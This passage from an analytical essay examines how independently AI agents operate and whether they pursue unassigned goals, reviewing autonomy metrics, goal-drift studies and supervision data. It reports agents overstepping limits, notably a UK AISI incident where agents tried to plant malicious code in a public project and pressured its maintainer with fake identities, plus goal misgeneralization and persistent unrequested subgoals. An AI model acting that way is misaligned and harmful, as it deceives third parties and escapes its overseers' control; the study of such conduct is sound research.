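The conclusion follows if subgoals do not count as an agent's own goals. "Serves" also has to mean "is aimed at", because agents make mistakes. The Friday agent that cancelled its user's meeting with a director did not help him, but its mistake was a bad judgement about its existing job.

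### Whether the principal fixes the goal

Instructions rarely settle everything an agent has to decide. Suppose the purchasing department had asked for ten thousand bearings "on the best terms available" instead of at the lowest price. One supplier offers them at $1.70 each with delivery in 20 days, and another at $1.78 with delivery in two. The faster offer costs $800 more in total. If the agent accepts it, it has treated getting the bearings 18 days sooner as worth at least $800, which nobody told it to do.

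A defender of the premise can reply that the agent was estimating what the department wanted, which fits Castelfranchi's idea of adoption. The department can check this by telling the agent that speed does not matter. If the agent then takes the cheaper offer, it was trying to serve the department's goal. Employees often fill gaps like this, and we still regard them as working for their employer.

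The reply is weaker if nobody in the department has ever thought about delivery times. The agent then has no existing preference to estimate, and its choice probably reflects habits from its training. But as long as it accepts correction, it has little independence in forming goals.

Training causes a more serious problem. While the grid controller was learning in simulation, engineers used a formula to award points for good results. Training strengthened whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not the engineers intended it. Suppose that in the simulation, lines became overloaded whenever, and only when, a certain solar park was producing at full power. A controller that learned to hold down the park's output would score as well as one that learned to relieve overloads. But on a sunny day when demand near the park is high and no line is close to its limit, only the first controller would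 cut the park's output, and it would do so for no good reason.

In this case, the network company assigned one goal and the controller's behaviour fits another. So the premise is false if it means that the principal determines what the agent actually pursues. It does not follow that the controller formed the other goal in any strong sense, because it never considered alternatives and picked one. Its behaviour results from a coincidence in the training data. Castelfranchi's list of where goals come from includes learning, which can produce new ends as well as new means. An agent can therefore have a goal that nobody assigned, without having made anything like a decision to adopt it.

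The best defence of the premise is that whoever has authority over an agent fixes its goal. The network company decides what its controller is for, so a controller that holds down the solar park is malfunctioning, not pursuing a goal of its own. This is often the right way to talk about a fault, particularly when somebody has to repair it or pay for it. But it makes the other premise false, since holding down the solar park does not serve the goal the company fixed. The argument works only if the agent pursues the goal it was assigned, and people have to examine the agent to find out whether it does.

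### Whether everything the agent does serves that goal

An agent can keep pursuing a subgoal after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps a file of notes between tasks, and during one negotiation it writes that it should always have three suppliers bidding. Months later, the department signs an exclusive contract with one of them. The agent reads its note and still asks the other two for quotes. Castelfranchi mentions a shift from means to end as one way agents acquire new final goals, and this looks like the beginning of such a shift.

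An agent's apparent goal may only be an old instruction that nobody has deleted. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes et al., 2015) distinguishes goals that an observer attributes to a system from goals that the system adopts. An observer can describe almost any system as if it had goals, but a system adopts a goal, in the paper's sense, only if it can consistently shape its behaviour to achieve it.

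Obstructing the agent can show which of these is happening. If its messages to the two suppliers bounce and it gives up, the note was probably just a leftover instruction. If it looks for another way to reach them, it is treating the quotes as a goal, though it might still believe that the department wants them. The most informative test is to tell the agent that the department doesn't want the quotes. An agent that understands this and carries on anyway, or that rewrites the note after someone deletes it, is no longer serving the goal it started with.

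Conflict with the principal's wishes is weaker evidence of an agent forming its own goals than persistence is. The calendar agent might fill the manager's week with blocks marked "hold" so that it always has somewhere to move a meeting. The blocks help it avoid clashes, as she asked, but leave her no time to offer a new client. She would be right to complain, even though the agent has only pursued her goal as she stated it. Writers on catastrophic risk worry about larger versions of this problem, in which an agent protects its access or resources because almost any goal is easier to achieve with them.

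The best defence of the premise is that most troubling behaviour by narrow agents has a more ordinary explanation than a new goal, such as a poor instruction, an outdated note or a mistake. That is probably true of many cases, but the argument works only if it is true of every case.

The argument does hold for an agent that gives up its guesses when someone corrects it, drops its subgoals when they stop being useful, and learned the goal its developers intended. A narrow job guarantees none of these, but it does limit the effect of an unassigned goal. A grid controller with a mistaken aim can pursue it only through switches, power stations and batteries, though on a large network it could still do a lot of damage.

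### Whether anyone's goals are their own

Some people will object that this discussion applies a double standard. People don't choose to feel hunger or fear heights, and many of their ambitions come from parents and teachers. If a goal that came from outside cannot be an agent's own, people have no goals of their own either. Castelfranchi's list groups the motives that evolution gave animals with those that engineers design into machines. Botelho and colleagues say that simple organisms, like computer programs, are rule-following mechanisms, and they believe that human behaviour also emerges from such mechanisms.

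One response is to accept, at least for machines, a very strict standard under which a goal installed by someone else is not the agent's own. Scheunemann and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's "intrinsic" motivation is usually installed by people, which makes it extrinsic. They use the term only in a technical sense, for a formula that imitates what motivates living things. But under this standard no manufactured system could have goals of its own, whatever it did, so the standard would be useless for comparing one agent with another.

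The strict standard is also doubtful for people. In an interview quoted in Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis called autonomy free from any external influence "a philosophical fantasy". He thought of autonomy as an ongoing process.

Escaping outside control would not give an agent its own goals. Sanchis built a program that travelled between computers and collected the names of the people logged in to each one. Sanchis made its decisions about how to travel partly random to protect it from any recurring form of command. This made the program harder to steer, but it still collected names wherever it went.

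More promising answers look at how a goal fits into the rest of an agent's life. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug but wish the craving did not move him to act. Someone else may think over an ambition she inherited from her parents and want to keep it. Her ambition is her own in a way that his craving is not, even though neither chose how the desire began.

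In *Robotics, Philosophy and the Problems of Autonomy* (2005), Pim Haselager suggested instead that a system's goals belong to it because of its body and its continuing effort to keep that body stable. On this view, the tyre robot's search for power is more plausibly its own goal than fitting tyres is, although its designers specified both. The calendar agent has no body to keep stable, so it would have no goals of its own.

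Frankfurt's idea is easier to apply to software, but it needs some care because a language model can readily write a paragraph endorsing its instructions and might write an equally fluent one rejecting them. Such a paragraph is good evidence of whether the agent endorses its instructions only if the evaluation in it affects what the agent then does.

Both philosophers allow a goal to be someone's own even if it started elsewhere. This is a good reason to define goal-forming independence to include revising and replacing goals, as well as originating them. A woman who became a doctor to please her parents can decide that she would rather run a bakery. The purchasing agent can abandon a tactic, a supplier or a whole negotiation, but its designers gave it no way to reconsider its goal of buying bearings cheaply.

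## Measuring how independently an agent runs

Finding out how often people step in while a purchasing agent works is easier than finding out whether it has reconsidered its goal. Interventions usually leave records, and anyone who can read the agent's software can see where it stops to ask a person.

Researchers measure operational autonomy from an agent's design, its behaviour on test tasks, or records of people using it. The results can differ for the same agent because people do not always use it as its developer expected.

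### Scoring an agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored agents by reading their source code instead of running them. This is inexpensive, and the agent can't do any harm during the assessment. They chose applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework of ready-made parts for agents. Developers control these parts through settings, which an assessor can look up and score. One setting determines whether an agent asks a person for input after every step ("always"), only about when to stop ("terminate"), or not at all ("never").

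Three researchers scored ten applications on five attributes. Two attributes, actions and environment, determine an agent's impact, meaning the consequences of what it can do. The other three concern oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | A sealed-off part of the computer | The internet and the computer itself | 1, 2, 7 |
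| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a maximum length | No maximum length | 2, 5, 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

A single score would also misrepresent an application called GPT-Academic, because an average would hide that it combines very wide reach with close supervision. It can run any code on the user's computer, with no limit on the number of steps, but it always consults the user.

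The researchers agreed on most scores. Their overall Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64. For actions it was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which do not appear in AutoGen's settings.

Even a clear setting can be misleading. An agent set to "always" may continue without its user after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. An application can also contain one agent that talks to the user and several others that work without any human input. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that reading the code does not show how an agent adjusts to its user's input while running.

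Their impact scores describe what an agent could do, which is closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency than to operational autonomy.

### Grading agents from their documentation

Most companies do not publish their agents' code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 30 widely used agents were fully closed products. It therefore graded the agents using public documentation, websites and demonstrations. The grades follow Feng and colleagues' scale, which rates an agent by its user's role, from 1 (operator) to 5 (observer).

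Chat assistants were mostly at Levels 1 to 3 because they typically carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Browser agents, which operate websites on the user's behalf, were at Levels 4 and 5. Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, gave users no practical way to steer them between sending a request and receiving the result.

Software for building business agents operates at Level 1 or 2 while an employee sets up an agent, because the employee makes most of the decisions. The finished agent often runs at Levels 3 to 5 and may start work whenever an email arrives. HubSpot's product, for example, requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

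A measure based only on interventions would miss human involvement that happens before a task starts. An employee might spend an hour setting limits for an agent and then not intervene in any of the tasks that follow, but those limits may restrain the agent more effectively than a long series of approvals.

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that run without human involvement. Those four may have such controls, since the researchers did not test the agents and only four developers sent substantive comments. The Index also can't show how common high autonomy is, because it included only agents with a fair amount of it. It left out agents built for a single field, so the grid controller and the purchasing agent would not have qualified.

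### Counting interventions on test tasks

An agent's design shows where it might stop for approval but not how often it does. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted these stops on test tasks. They wanted to protect agents against prompt injection without asking the user to approve every consequential action.

The software labels data as trusted or untrusted. Once the model has read untrusted data, such as an email from a stranger, whatever it produces next is also untrusted. If the model then attempts a consequential tool call, the software blocks the call until a person approves it.

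The researchers use two measures. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of interventions on the tasks that an agent completes successfully. The task completion rate with at most *k* interventions, or TCR@k, is

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most *k* interventions each ÷ all tasks attempted.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It fails two and completes the other eight with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 interventions. Its load is the sum of these numbers, which is 12. Its completion rate depends on how many interventions its user will put up with:

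| Most interventions allowed per task | Tasks completed | TCR@k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30% |
| 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 7 | 70% |
| No limit | 8 | 80% |

The 80% figure measures how well the agent works with all the help it asks for, while the 30% figure measures how much it can do alone. A company comparing two agents would want both. The load is harder to interpret by itself because it excludes failed tasks. An agent that completed only the three easiest tasks would have a load of zero despite being much less useful.

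Kolluri and colleagues tested several agents on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action had an average load of 48.2. When it asked only about actions that failed the security check, its load fell to 32.4, and it completed as many tasks. The researchers also built an agent called Prudentia, which receives the security rules in advance and can take them into account when planning. It completed 59.1% of the tasks with no interventions, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked.

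To get these figures, the researchers counted tool calls that failed the security check and assumed that a person would have approved them, rather than observing real users. The figures therefore measure how often each design would ask for help, but not whether users would read the requests or make good decisions about them.

Counting interventions also ignores how much each one covers. Prudentia can ask its user to vouch for a whole document instead of approving each action that follows from it. In the researchers' example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items. Vouching for the email takes one intervention instead of ten. This saves the user time, but the agent then takes ten actions that nobody has checked individually.

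Lassiter and Bent describe two simpler measures, which they attribute to a 2026 paper by Xu. One is how often supervisors step in per task, and the other is total interventions divided by total steps. An organisation can calculate both from its own records, including those of failed tasks. But a low rate might mean either that the agent needed little help or that nobody was paying attention.

### How difficult a task an agent can finish alone

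Lassiter and Bent also note that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A measure that Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues proposed in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) is a clear example. They define autonomy as the most complex task that an agent can complete by itself with acceptable reliability:

autonomy = the largest *k* for which the success rate at complexity *k* is at least *H*.

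*H* is the success rate the user requires, and *k* is the number of meaningful steps in the task. The researchers find these steps by dividing a record of the agent's work and merging repetitive actions such as clicks. If an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 62% of four-step tasks, its autonomy is 3 when *H* is 80% and 4 when *H* is 60%.

Wang and colleagues applied this to records of agents' work on existing benchmarks. In software engineering, one of the fields where agents do best, success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex. Most fields had few or no tasks with more than six steps, so the results provide little evidence about longer tasks.

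This measure can help a manager decide which tasks to give an agent, but the score would stay the same even if the manager then insisted on approving every step. Wang and colleagues call the measure a "capability boundary".

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the method has three parts. METR runs a model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

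probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(a − b·log₂ t)</sup>),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *a* and *b* are numbers that METR estimates from the results. Suppose *a* is 4.8, *b* is 0.6 and *t* is in minutes. The probability is 50% when log₂ *t* is 8, so the 50% horizon is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. But the same model's 80% horizon would be only about 52 minutes, which is more relevant to someone who cannot afford many failures.

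METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates time horizons using more than a hundred software tasks. The latest estimate within the range METR considers reliable is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

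A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take to do a task, not how long the model ran. The model might have finished a 12-hour task in 40 minutes. The horizon also doesn't measure independence, since no model gets human help during the tests. A model with a five-minute horizon works as independently there as one with a 12-hour horizon, but succeeds on fewer long tasks.

Wang and colleagues add that human completion time is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it depends on people's abilities as well as on the task. Their own measure, a count of steps, avoids this problem but does not account for how hard each step is.

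### How people supervise Claude Code

The most detailed evidence from actual use comes from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, which combined two sources. Records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contain whole sessions, so Anthropic could see how long the agent worked and when people stopped it. Traffic from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build its models into their own products, covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only analyse individual tool calls and could not link them into sessions.

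For Claude Code, the study measured the length of turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

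Nearly all the change was therefore in very long turns, and most people's use hardly changed. Anthropic argues that the longest turns show where autonomy is heading. That may be right, but a small group of enthusiasts could account for much of the increase.

Turn length is also only loosely related to autonomy. Anthropic offers a faster version of one model that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing text would take the faster version only 18 minutes, with no more involvement from the user. Splitting the work among several agents at once also shortens the turn without involving the user more. Conversely, an agent that waits half an hour for a program to finish has a long turn but may decide very little during it.

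Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, in which the agent does not ask before acting. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong, which is a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop supervision.

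This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't follow a typical user over time. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start. The product's defaults also matter because every new user begins with manual approval.

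Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. According to Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had already received enough help. An interruption rate of 9% therefore shows that some users were watching, but it doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes they caught.

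Claude Code also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for asking, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask necessary ones.

### Ratings of 998,481 tool calls

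To study a wider range of agents, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, using a scale from 1 to 10 for each. The company then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

Most actions were low-risk, while autonomy varied more. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. It is probably the closest match to the calendar agent, although a reminder does not move anyone's meeting. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The group with the highest listed risk, which involved hiding code that steals access keys, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes many of these calls came from security tests but could not confirm this.

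Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as involving a person in some way. It classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. People were involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. This may be because approving every step becomes impractical in a long task.

These numbers depend on Claude's ability to work out from a single tool call what people were doing. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, if an agent was sorting customer messages, Claude could mistake one of them for an instruction to the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

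The 73% figure is an upper bound only on the involvement that was visible to Claude. The true figure could be lower, but it could also be higher because there may be later review that Anthropic cannot see.

Another problem is that Claude rated the use of Anthropic's own models and may have systematic blind spots about its own behaviour. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Ratings by another company's model would help show how much any blind spots affect the scores. Anthropic describes the scores as useful for comparing actions, so a score of 7.6 does not mean an agent is 76% autonomous.

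The sample is also made up of tool calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files 200 times has 50 times as much influence on the averages as a scheduling agent that makes four calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and sales, finance and e-commerce for a few per cent each.

### Evidence from other sources

A survey of developers suggests that agents have a similar degree of freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey responses about 86 agents in regular or trial use and interviews with 20 development teams. Of the 60 developers who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

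The interviews help explain these numbers. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the order of the steps in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then assesses whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works alone within each stage but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict checks on the results.

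Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of respondents relied on people to evaluate their agents' output. Only 31 people answered this question, which concerned how developers check whether an agent works properly, often before its release. Anthropic's 73% is a share of tool calls, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence.

The survey relies on what developers report, and many of those developers came from the researchers' professional networks. A "step" can mean anything from a quick search to several minutes of work. The researchers gathered the data between April and November 2025 and advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The survey is still useful because it includes other companies' models and fields such as banking and health care.

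The AI Agent Index seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings, since many of the agents it covers can run at Level 4 or 5. But for the Index, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable version of each agent that someone could readily set up, while Pan and colleagues asked developers how they had set up their own agents. A product can allow long unsupervised runs even if most of its customers never use them.

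Other companies' usage records provide less evidence. Anthropic cites a 2025 study of Perplexity users by Yang and colleagues, which found that productivity and learning tasks were the most common. This shows what people use the product for, but not how closely they supervise it. Anthropic also cites a 2025 finding by Sarkar that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. This fits the rise in automatic approval, but accepting finished code is a different decision from letting an agent act without asking.

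Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, up to April 2026. The later study covers a longer period but still can't show whether people supervise other companies' agents, or agents in other kinds of work, in the same way. Software is unusually easy to supervise because a user can run it to see whether it works, whereas a purchasing manager can't test a contract that way.

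### The evidence for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in use. Its first main reason is that the longest turns lengthened gradually, without jumps when new models came out. Second, between August and December 2025, interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Third, METR's tests indicated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

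The gradual increase suggests that something besides new models affected how long people let the agent work. Users may have come to trust it more, as Anthropic proposes, but that would not show that they could have trusted it earlier without getting worse results. They may also have adopted each new model over several weeks, which would smooth out any jump caused by its release.

The change among Anthropic's staff has a simpler explanation, which is that a better agent succeeds more often and needs less help. Both numbers would improve even if people had always given the agent exactly as much autonomy as it could handle. An overhang exists only if people could step in less with the same model and get equally good results.

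The comparison with METR's figure is the weakest of the three. If an agent takes 20 minutes to complete a task that would take a person five hours, its user has taken full advantage of a five-hour horizon, but the records show a 20-minute turn. Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable, yet it still takes them together as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. METR's figure is also for a 50% chance of success, and a user who depends on the results may reasonably want better odds.

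In Pan and colleagues' interviews, developers said they deliberately limited their agents because reliability was their biggest problem. If those limits were necessary, short runs reflect what the agents can handle in real work, and test scores overstate it. But the developers may have been too cautious, especially if they formed their views with older models.

A company could test for an overhang by giving the same agent similar tasks and randomly assigning each one to closer or looser supervision. If the results were equally good under looser supervision, that would show people had been stepping in more than necessary. Some users could probably supervise less, but without such a test nobody knows how many or by how much.

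### What to measure for a grid controller or a negotiating agent

Most of these measures suit agents that take on a task and then report back. The grid controller may run for months without a natural stopping point, so the length of its turns would be a poor measure of its independence. Its operators could instead count how often they override it and compare this with how often they had the chance to do so.

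Suppose the controller sends 10,000 commands in a month, 9,000 of which take effect before anyone could read them, and the operators override four. Their intervention rate is 0.04%, but this is weak evidence that they trust the controller and rarely disagree with it, because they could have intervened in only 1,000 commands. The controller had complete operational autonomy over the other 9,000, even if the company's procedures gave operators a veto.

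The company would therefore need to record how long operators have to check each command and how long a proper check takes. It could also insert bad commands into a training simulator and count how many the operators stop. This would help distinguish operators who rarely intervene because the controller is working well from those who have stopped paying attention. Recording how often the controller reaches the limits of its operating envelope would show whether those limits affect its decisions.

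For the purchasing agent, the number of tool calls is a poor guide because most of them commit the manufacturer to nothing. If the agent sends 400 messages to suppliers and a person signs all five of the offers it wants to accept, nearly 99% of its actions have no approval, but a person has approved every purchase. A more useful measure is

share of spending without approval = value of purchases that nobody approved ÷ value of all purchases.

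Suppose the department lets the agent make purchases under $1,000 without approval. In one month, it places 40 orders of $500 each on its own and two orders of $20,000 each with approval. It has made 95% of the purchases alone, but these account for only a third of the spending.

A signature may also come too late to influence much. The person signing sees the final offer but may not know which suppliers the agent ignored or which better offers it turned down. The department should record how often its staff reject or change an offer, how long they spend on each one, and whether they can see the earlier bargaining. If staff approve every offer within seconds, the agent is effectively making the large purchases alone too.

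## Testing whether an agent pursues goals it was not given

The purchasing department can count the purchases that nobody approved, but it can only infer its agent's goal from what the agent did. Several goals may fit the same actions.

Suppose the agent has bought from one supplier for six months. If that supplier was the cheapest every time, the agent did what the department wanted. But the agent would have placed the same orders if it favoured that supplier at any price, or if it always took the first acceptable offer. The department can't tell which explanation is right until another supplier offers a lower price, and even then, a single order from the usual supplier could be a mistake.

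Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions of an agent. They define goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, so an agent could do well on much of this dimension just by pursuing assigned goals efficiently. Evidence that an agent forms goals independently has to show that it pursues something nobody assigned. Researchers have looked for such evidence by measuring how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour, by putting agents under pressure to abandon a goal, and by counting actions that nobody requested.

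### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a formula:

goal-directedness = average log-probability of the agent's actions, assuming it pursues the goal − average log-probability, assuming it acts at random.

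The log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what the agent did. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Because an agent may be bad at pursuing its goal, the researchers consider every level of competence and use the one that best predicts its behaviour.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50. Predicting a random choice gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements equally well.

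The same arithmetic applies to the grid controller that learned to hold down a solar park's output instead of relieving overloads. Suppose the controller only has to choose whether to cut the park's output. Both goals required the same choices in training, so each predicts those choices perfectly and scores 0.69. Engineers then test the controller in 100 new situations, including 20 in which the park is at full power but no line is overloaded. If the controller cuts the output in those 20 as well, "hold down the park" still scores 0.69, but "relieve overloads" predicts only 80 of the 100 choices and scores 0.19.

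MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on simple programs that moved across a grid of 40 squares towards a target. The score fell towards zero as the programs made more random moves. In another test, the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the assigned goal fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when a computer searched for whatever goal best predicted the programs' moves, the score stayed high, because the search found the narrower goal of reaching the nearest target squares. Nobody had assigned that goal, and the programs had not formed it either, since they were just taking a short route.

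A subgoal can also look like a final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate result, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards that result as towards the outcome. If the purchasing agent can lower the price only by getting rival quotes, its behaviour will be at least as good evidence that it wants quotes as that it wants a low price.

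To use the measure, researchers have to be able to run different behaviours in the agent's surroundings, so records of a deployed agent are not enough. They can also miss a goal they didn't think to test for, and MacDermott and colleagues caution that a low score does not prove that an agent has no goal.

### Whether an agent does its best

An agent can fail at a goal because it lacks the ability, even if it is trying its hardest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, account for this by comparing an agent with what its own abilities would allow:

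goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − result of random choices).

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model's measurements of the blocks contained random errors, but it could measure each block more than once. The researchers also tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height as a task on its own, and calculated how tall a tower it could have built with that accuracy. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model's abilities would allow 17, and it builds 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so it scores 0.75.

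Most of the eight models tested did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. However, their ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the test measures a fairly stable trait.

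A low score could mean that the agent has a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. But their test covers only the goal in the prompt, so it cannot show that another goal exists or identify it. A high score doesn't rule out another goal, since an agent could do its assigned job well while pursuing something else.

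*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests behaviour by first checking an agent's abilities, then changing the agent's surroundings and giving it tasks with several goals. It also uses probes, small programs that try to extract particular information from a model's internal activity, to find out whether that activity contains information about the goal.

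Probes could help when two goals lead to the same actions, but an agent can represent a goal without pursuing it. To bargain well, the purchasing agent has to keep track of the supplier's wish for a high price. A probe that detected a representation of this wish would not show that the agent was pursuing a high price itself.

### Goal-drift tests

A goal-drift test checks whether an agent departs from a known goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, defines drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when it faces competing goals, or after it has pursued another goal as a means to an end. The baseline matters because agents make ordinary mistakes. If an agent acts against its goal 4% of the time in neutral conditions and 19% of the time under pressure, only the extra 15 percentage points suggest drift.

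The researchers used a simulated environment in which different goals required incompatible actions. They followed agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure.

Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents became more prone to pattern-matching as their contexts grew longer. An agent with hundreds of its own past actions in its context may repeat them even after its instructions have changed. This would be more like a habit than a new goal, but the agent's principal would still get the wrong result. The habit could also resemble a subgoal that the agent kept after it stopped being useful, like the purchasing agent's old note about always having three bidders.

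Newer models seem better at resisting direct pressure to abandon a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models held to this goal well under pressure. But when they received a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often continued in the same direction.

The agents may have copied the pattern or taken the history as a sign of what their principal wanted. A new employee who finds that a predecessor always paid one supplier extra might reasonably assume the boss had approved it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the agent the same history with a note that the earlier trades were mistakes. If the agent returned to maximising profits, it had probably misread its instructions. If it kept following the pattern, habit or an unassigned goal would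 be more likely.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

Pressure tests can only detect departures their designers anticipated. Another approach is to let agents work on a task and record what they do beyond it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an accident in July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a system on which AISI was testing agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve challenges on simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

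In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
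| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five runs with Mythos 5 included such an action, compared with one in twelve overall. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent events. The number of runs is a better basis for comparing models, although ten runs is still a small number.

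AISI concluded that the agents acted this way to complete their assigned task. On this account, deceiving a stranger was a subgoal, and the agents had formed no final goal of their own. The test's design also contributed. Some prompts contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where their instructions were enough to solve it properly.

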